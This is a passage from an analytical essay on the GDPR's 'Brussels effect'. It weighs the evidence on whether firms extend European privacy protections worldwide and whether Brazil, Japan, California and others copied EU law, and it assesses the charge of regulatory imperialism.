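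The two reasons lead to different predictions about which firms extend the rule. If separation costs matter most, uniform protection should be more common among sites with a large share of European visitors, which lose less by extending the rule, and among smaller sites, which find it harder to recover the fixed cost of a second system. Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites in his hand-coded sample that had strengthened their terms for at least some users. The share of European visitors had no statistically significant relationship with uniform treatment, and larger sites were more likely to treat users uniformly, contrary to the prediction. His model estimates that a typical online shop with about 22 million monthly visitors has a 23.5% chance of extending its new protections to everyone, compared with 40.2% for a shop with 113 million visitors and 80.6% for a dating or adult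 site with 22 million.

The result for dating and adult sites fits voluntary compliance well, because their customers have obvious reasons to want discretion and there is little reason to think separation is unusually expensive for these sites. For the largest companies, Frankenreiter suggests that customers may worry more about powerful firms, or that the firms hoped to persuade American politicians that a new privacy law was unnecessary. The sample of seventy sites may have been too small to detect a modest influence of European visitors. It was also drawn from a list of highly visited sites, which leaves out the small businesses that would struggle most to run two systems.

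Marotta-Wurgler and Davis instead read their evidence as consistent with the view that firms extend European terms because keeping separate standards is costly. They found that firms were more likely to extend terms that were cheap to comply with. This supports their reading less than it seems to, because cheap compliance makes extension more attractive whatever the firm's motive, and it does not show that keeping separate standards would have been expensive.

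Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that American staff take the GDPR more seriously when European colleagues tell them it is important. This would be another mechanism, working through professional norms inside the firm. A European office can also widen the law's reach under Article 3, so some of these firms may have thought that the GDPR covered more of their business. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for a related explanation, that firms feared sanctions if their American policy somehow came to apply to EU residents. This differs from the concern that a European office brings American users under the GDPR.

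The best independent evidence on the cost of separating visitors by location comes from the software that websites use. Yu and colleagues detected a connection to the geolocation service of OneTrust, which supplies consent banners, in 23.6% of visits to the global sites. With such services, websites no longer have to build their own system for telling a German visitor from an American one. Separation had become cheap by 2025, and many sites did separate their visitors, as the theory predicts. Cost is unlikely to explain why other sites still showed a banner to everyone. They probably did so because showing it to more visitors costs little, particularly where local law lets the site keep tracking them anyway.

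How long a company keeps GDPR rights in place outside Europe also depends on whether it extended them by choice or because separating its users would cost too much. A company that can easily separate its users can withdraw a right from some of them when the benefits no longer justify it. In April 2018, for example, Airbnb's American policy allowed anyone to request the erasure of their personal information, but in January 2019 the company changed the text to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

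Frankenreiter, writing in ProMarket, called Google's and Facebook's global policies "outliers, not the norm". That describes his sample fairly, but counting websites gives a small service the same weight as Google. He also reports that four of the five biggest online services chose to comply with the GDPR globally, at least in their policies. The GDPR could therefore have affected a much larger share of people outside Europe than of websites, although these companies appear able to withdraw that protection.

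Evidence from Switzerland, which is outside the EU, suggests that domestic law still affected privacy practice after the GDPR. Switzerland revised its privacy law in 2023, five years after the GDPR began to apply. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) reports that compliance rose after the revision, based on an assessment of Swiss privacy policies made with the help of the language model GPT-5. Among local websites, 18% named an automated generator as the source of their policy, and policies from generators scored up to 15 percentage points higher on compliance. Many local sites probably have no customers in the EU, so Bradford's theory does not predict that they would follow the GDPR, whereas a Swiss statute can bind them directly.

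## Evidence from legislatures: did other countries copy the GDPR?

In an April column for Project Syndicate, Bradford (2020) wrote that nearly 120 countries had adopted privacy laws, most of which resembled the EU's. Her examples include Brazil, Japan, South Africa and Colombia, according to The Trumpet's excerpt from the column, *How Europe rules the digital economy*.

### Counting privacy laws

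Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has surveyed the world's privacy laws about every two years since 2011. He tabulates the main features of each law and tracks amendments, pending bills and countries with no law. By March 2025 he had counted 172 countries with privacy laws, starting with Sweden in 1973 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). The International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 144 at about the same time (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran (2021) point out in *Catalyzing Privacy Law* that the total depends on which laws the counter considers comprehensive.

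Neither figure measures how many countries copied the GDPR. Greenleaf's total includes the EU's own members, and removing all 27 leaves 145. His count had already reached 120 by February 2017 (Schwartz 2019, *Global Data Privacy*), more than a year before the GDPR applied. Many of the older laws resemble EU law because they follow the 1995 directive or Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty of the Council of Europe. The Council is separate from the EU, and a country that joins its convention accepts European rules by treaty, which the definition of the Brussels effect excludes.

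Countries did not adopt their first privacy laws at a faster rate after the GDPR. An average of 5.4 countries a year have done so since 2020. That is above the average of 3.3 a year since 1973, but Greenleaf and a co-author counted 62 new laws in the decade to 2020, or about six a year, and most of that decade came before the GDPR applied. The slight slowdown may only mean that fewer countries were left without a law. Counting countries also misses amendments, because a country that rewrites its law is still counted once. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, his survey for 2023 and 2024, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions now matter more than new laws.

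Individual provisions are better evidence of copying. In 2018 Greenleaf observed that a surprising number of countries outside Europe had already enacted rights to move data between services or have it erased, under the influence of GDPR drafts that had circulated since 2011. Chander and Schwartz found in *Privacy and/or Trade* that more than sixty countries outside the EU now run their own adequacy tests before letting personal data leave. So many legislatures are unlikely to have invented this test independently, but the 1995 directive already contained it, so some may have copied the older law.

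### Brazil: a close copy with lower fines

Brazil passed its Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, or General Data Protection Law, in August 2018, three months after the GDPR began to apply. Schwartz cites it as proof of how easily other countries can adopt the European model, since Brazil copied even the name. Like the GDPR, the Brazilian law covers government and business and requires a legal ground for each use of personal data.

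Brazil's legislators also made changes. Their law has ten legal grounds for processing personal data, where the GDPR has six. One of the additions is the protection of credit, which suits lenders and credit bureaus. Fines can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation, while the GDPR allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover. When Nigeria drew on the GDPR in 2019, it also lowered the maximum fine, to 2% of worldwide turnover.

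Brazil's Ministry of Justice first consulted the public on a draft privacy law in 2010, before the European Commission proposed the GDPR. The demand for a law therefore did not begin with exporters that had adapted to the GDPR and wanted their rivals to bear the same costs. The GDPR may still have shaped the final text and given Brazil's Congress a reason to finish it in 2018.

### Japan: stricter rules for European data

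Japan passed its Act on the Protection of Personal Information in 2003. In a 2014 book, Greenleaf called his chapter on Japan "The Illusion of Protection", partly because he found no evidence that the authorities enforced the act. Japan then changed its rules in two stages, only the first of which protected its own residents. Less than five years after the book came out, the Commission decided that Japan protected personal data adequately.

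The Japanese parliament's 2015 amendments to the act applied to everyone. They widened the definition of sensitive data, gave people more rights, limited what companies could do with data they passed to others, and strengthened the data protection authority. They also adopted the European idea of restricting data exports. A Japanese company may now send personal data abroad only if the person consents, the other country offers equivalent protection, or the recipient takes specified precautions.

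Adequacy negotiations between Japan and the EU began in January 2017 and produced binding Supplementary Rules for data received from the EU. Japanese law did not class sexual orientation or trade-union membership as sensitive information. The new rules require companies in Japan to give such information special protection if it came from the EU, but not if they collected it from someone in Japan. Companies must also anonymise data from the EU irreversibly, whereas the ordinary Japanese standard counts some data as anonymous even if someone could still re-identify the person. Japan's regulator thus added these protections only for data from the EU, much as many websites show a consent banner only to European visitors.

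The two governments pushed for the agreement themselves. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker made data flows a priority. On 17 July 2018 the EU and Japan signed a trade agreement covering more than 600 million people and announced that they had also agreed on adequacy. The final decision followed on 23 January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU's protection in return. This was the first adequacy decision to work in both directions. *Cooperative Data Privacy* presents the decision as the most significant way Japan promoted its own model for international data flows.

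Schwartz concludes that Japan did not follow Bradford's sequence, in which exporters adjust first and then lobby at home. He believes Japan chose European privacy law partly on its merits, much as it had adopted Germany's civil code in 1896 after considering alternatives. The Supplementary Rules are hard to explain that way, because a government that thought information about sexual orientation needed special protection would presumably have protected its own residents too. The 2015 amendments fit his explanation better because they applied to everyone and came before the formal talks, although Japan may already have been preparing for those talks.

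### California: a different law with local backers

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and journalists soon called it "GDPR lite". Schwartz also counts it as a success for European ideas. Chander and colleagues disagree because they found the act stricter than the GDPR on some points and less strict on others.

The GDPR and California's law differ mainly in who has to act first. A company that relies on consent under the GDPR has to ask before it uses someone's data, while a company in California may generally collect and sell an adult's data until the person objects. In a student note comparing the two laws, Park describes this as the difference between opt-in and opt-out consent. For example, if a visitor ignores a website's notice about selling their browsing history, the site can go ahead with the sale in California but not in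 France, if it relies on consent there.

Chander and colleagues credit the California Consumer Privacy Act to a small network of determined people in the state. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid to put a privacy measure on the ballot, then withdrew it in return for the legislature passing the act. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies had funded a campaign against the measure, although Facebook stopped in April 2018. On Bradford's account, companies that had just paid to comply with the GDPR should have welcomed a law that imposed similar costs on their domestic competitors. Their opposition is only partial evidence against her account, because the Californian rules differed enough from the GDPR to create new costs for them too.

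Chander and colleagues also ask why European law would have taken so long to influence American legislators, given that the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995. The GDPR carried much larger fines and received far more publicity than the directive, so it may still have affected the timing of California's act. Chander and colleagues have a stronger case on content, because the privacy bills that followed in other American states and in Congress resembled California's law more than the EU's.

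Ideas have also moved from North America to Europe. According to Schwartz, the GDPR's duty to report data breaches goes back to a 2002 California statute. Its special protection for children came from a 1998 US federal law, and "privacy by design" came from Ontario, where the privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian had championed it. A foreign law may therefore resemble the GDPR because both drew on the same North American source.

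### Exporters, adequacy and a ready template

None of these three histories clearly follows Bradford's sequence. Schwartz reaches the same conclusion about an older case, the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Few American companies had adopted EU-style data protection by then, and American companies had not lobbied for the agreement. The American negotiator, David Aaron, recalled that the idea "just popped into" his head in his European counterpart's office. About 4,500 companies had joined by 2015, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the agreement and ruled that adequate protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own.

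Schwartz chose his cases, however, because the governments had negotiated with the EU over data transfers, so they are likely to show the influence of negotiation. To find out how often exporters drive legislation, researchers would also need to study countries that passed privacy laws without seeking an adequacy decision. The Cato Institute's account of American technology firms lobbying Congress fits the first steps of Bradford's sequence. But a federal law could also override California's, so these firms may have wanted relief from a stricter state law as much as higher costs for their competitors.

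The influence of adequacy on legislation is better documented. Switzerland, for example, began revising its privacy law to keep the adequacy decision it had held since 2000. The higher compliance on Swiss websites after the 2023 revision may therefore result partly from EU pressure, even though a Swiss statute produced it. The incentive has limits, since a government can legislate and still be refused adequacy. Saluste (2021) compares Australia, which was refused adequacy, with New Zealand, which obtained it.

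Some governments have even less choice. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, includes Albania in its map of GDPR-style laws because the country passed a law in December 2024 that explicitly aligns with the GDPR. Albania is a candidate for EU membership and has to adopt EU law to join.

The availability of a ready template explains which law a country copies once it has decided to legislate, but not why it legislates. European countries began passing general privacy statutes in the 1970s, and the EU later had to harmonise them so that data could move within its market, which produced a single text covering most of the economy. American privacy law is much harder to copy because it is scattered across separate statutes for different sectors. A government may legislate because its own voters want privacy or because it wants an adequacy decision, and in both cases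 choose the EU's text because it is the most convenient. Copying the text does not guarantee that anyone will apply the law, as the near-absence of consent banners on South Korea's local websites suggests.

### How researchers measured the spread of competition law

Bradford has stronger evidence of legal copying in competition law, where the EU and the United States have long promoted rival models. In *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) coded dozens of provisions in the competition laws of 126 countries between 1957 and 2010. They compared each law's provisions with both models to see which it resembled more, rather than treating every new competition law as a sign of European influence.

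Most countries' competition laws were closer to the EU's than to those of the United States. Other countries began to copy the European model more than the American one in the 1990s, and its lead kept growing, even though the United States had passed its first antitrust statute almost 70 years before the EU had any competition rules. Bradford and colleagues attribute this partly to the EU requiring many trading partners to adopt a competition law in return for market access, and partly to its detailed rules being easier to copy. They also mention the Brussels effect. The similarity scores show whose law spread, but not how much each of these causes contributed.

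Two later studies examined what happens after a country adopts its first law. Bradford, Chilton and Linos (2023), in *The Gravity of Legal Diffusion*, used an equation that economists use to predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They found that larger economies, and countries closer to the EU, were more likely to keep moving their competition laws towards the EU's. Chilton, Bradford and Linos (2024), in *Dynamic Diffusion*, divided countries into those that converge on the leading regulator's law, those that adapt their laws away from it, and those that stop legislating. The gravity result fits the view that trade with the EU drives copying, but the EU's neighbours are also the countries most likely to want membership or a close association agreement, so distance may partly measure political pressure.

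No comparable dataset seems to exist for privacy law. Bradford's CV (2026) lists a series of studies built on the competition data but none that codes privacy statutes in this way. Greenleaf's tables come closest. To measure the GDPR's influence, researchers would have to separate the provisions it introduced from those already in the 1995 directive or Convention 108, and record when each country adopted them. They could then check whether adoption followed exporters' lobbying, an application for adequacy or a trade negotiation. Until someone does this, Bradford's statement that most privacy laws resemble the EU's is plausible as a description but cannot support a claim about market forces.

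### The charge of regulatory imperialism

Some critics consider the spread of EU rules a form of imperialism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that advocates lighter regulation of technology, made this case in January 2026 in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. The paper argues that poorer countries adopt European rules under economic pressure, with no say in their content, and then lack the money and staff to apply them. It urges these countries not to do the same with the EU's AI Act.

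Adequacy decisions are ITIF's best example. It cites a study that found that countries with such decisions increased their digital trade by up to 14%. But only two of the 16 decisions it counted, those for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries in the Global South. Kenya modelled its 2019 law on the GDPR, although the African Union already had a data protection convention. The EU supported the Kenyan bill and later presented it as a model, but by January 2026 it had not given Kenya an adequacy decision. India and South Africa had also passed GDPR-style laws without receiving one.

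ITIF's evidence on economic harm is weaker. It cites estimates that restrictions on data flows reduced gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR applied only in the last seven months of that period, so these figures cannot measure the cost of copying it. ITIF also blames the GDPR for requirements to store data locally, but the GDPR does not require companies to keep data in Europe. Companies can export data to countries without an adequacy decision under standard contracts approved by the Commission or binding rules within a corporate group. These alternatives cost more, which disadvantages those countries.

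In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford answered the imperialism charge by arguing that the EU regulates mainly to build its own single market and that its influence abroad is largely an unintended side effect. Her argument is convincing for a case like Dow's, where the company itself chose what to sell outside Europe.

Her reply explains why the EU created the adequacy test, but it is less good at explaining how the EU now uses it. The EU restricted data exports to protect people in Europe, so that companies could not escape its privacy rules by processing Europeans' data in countries that had none. But the Commission has since sought influence over other countries' laws, so this influence is not a by-product. In 2017 it announced that, when choosing countries for adequacy talks, it would consider whether their laws could serve as a model for their regions. Věra Jourová, then the justice commissioner,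 said of the GDPR, "We want to set the global standard."

Bradford's wider definition of the de jure form makes the problem harder to avoid. If the definition includes laws that governments pass to win an adequacy decision, part of the Brussels effect is deliberate policy. Her reply stands if those laws are excluded, but the effect then accounts for fewer of the world's privacy laws.

The charge of imperialism is most persuasive where a country has too little bargaining power to negotiate an exception. Kenya adopted much of the European text for its whole population but did not get the decision that would have made data transfers from Europe easier. The charge fits the agreement with Japan poorly, because Japan obtained recognition in return and kept its own rules for its own residents. The United States received an arrangement that did not require Congress to pass a general privacy law.
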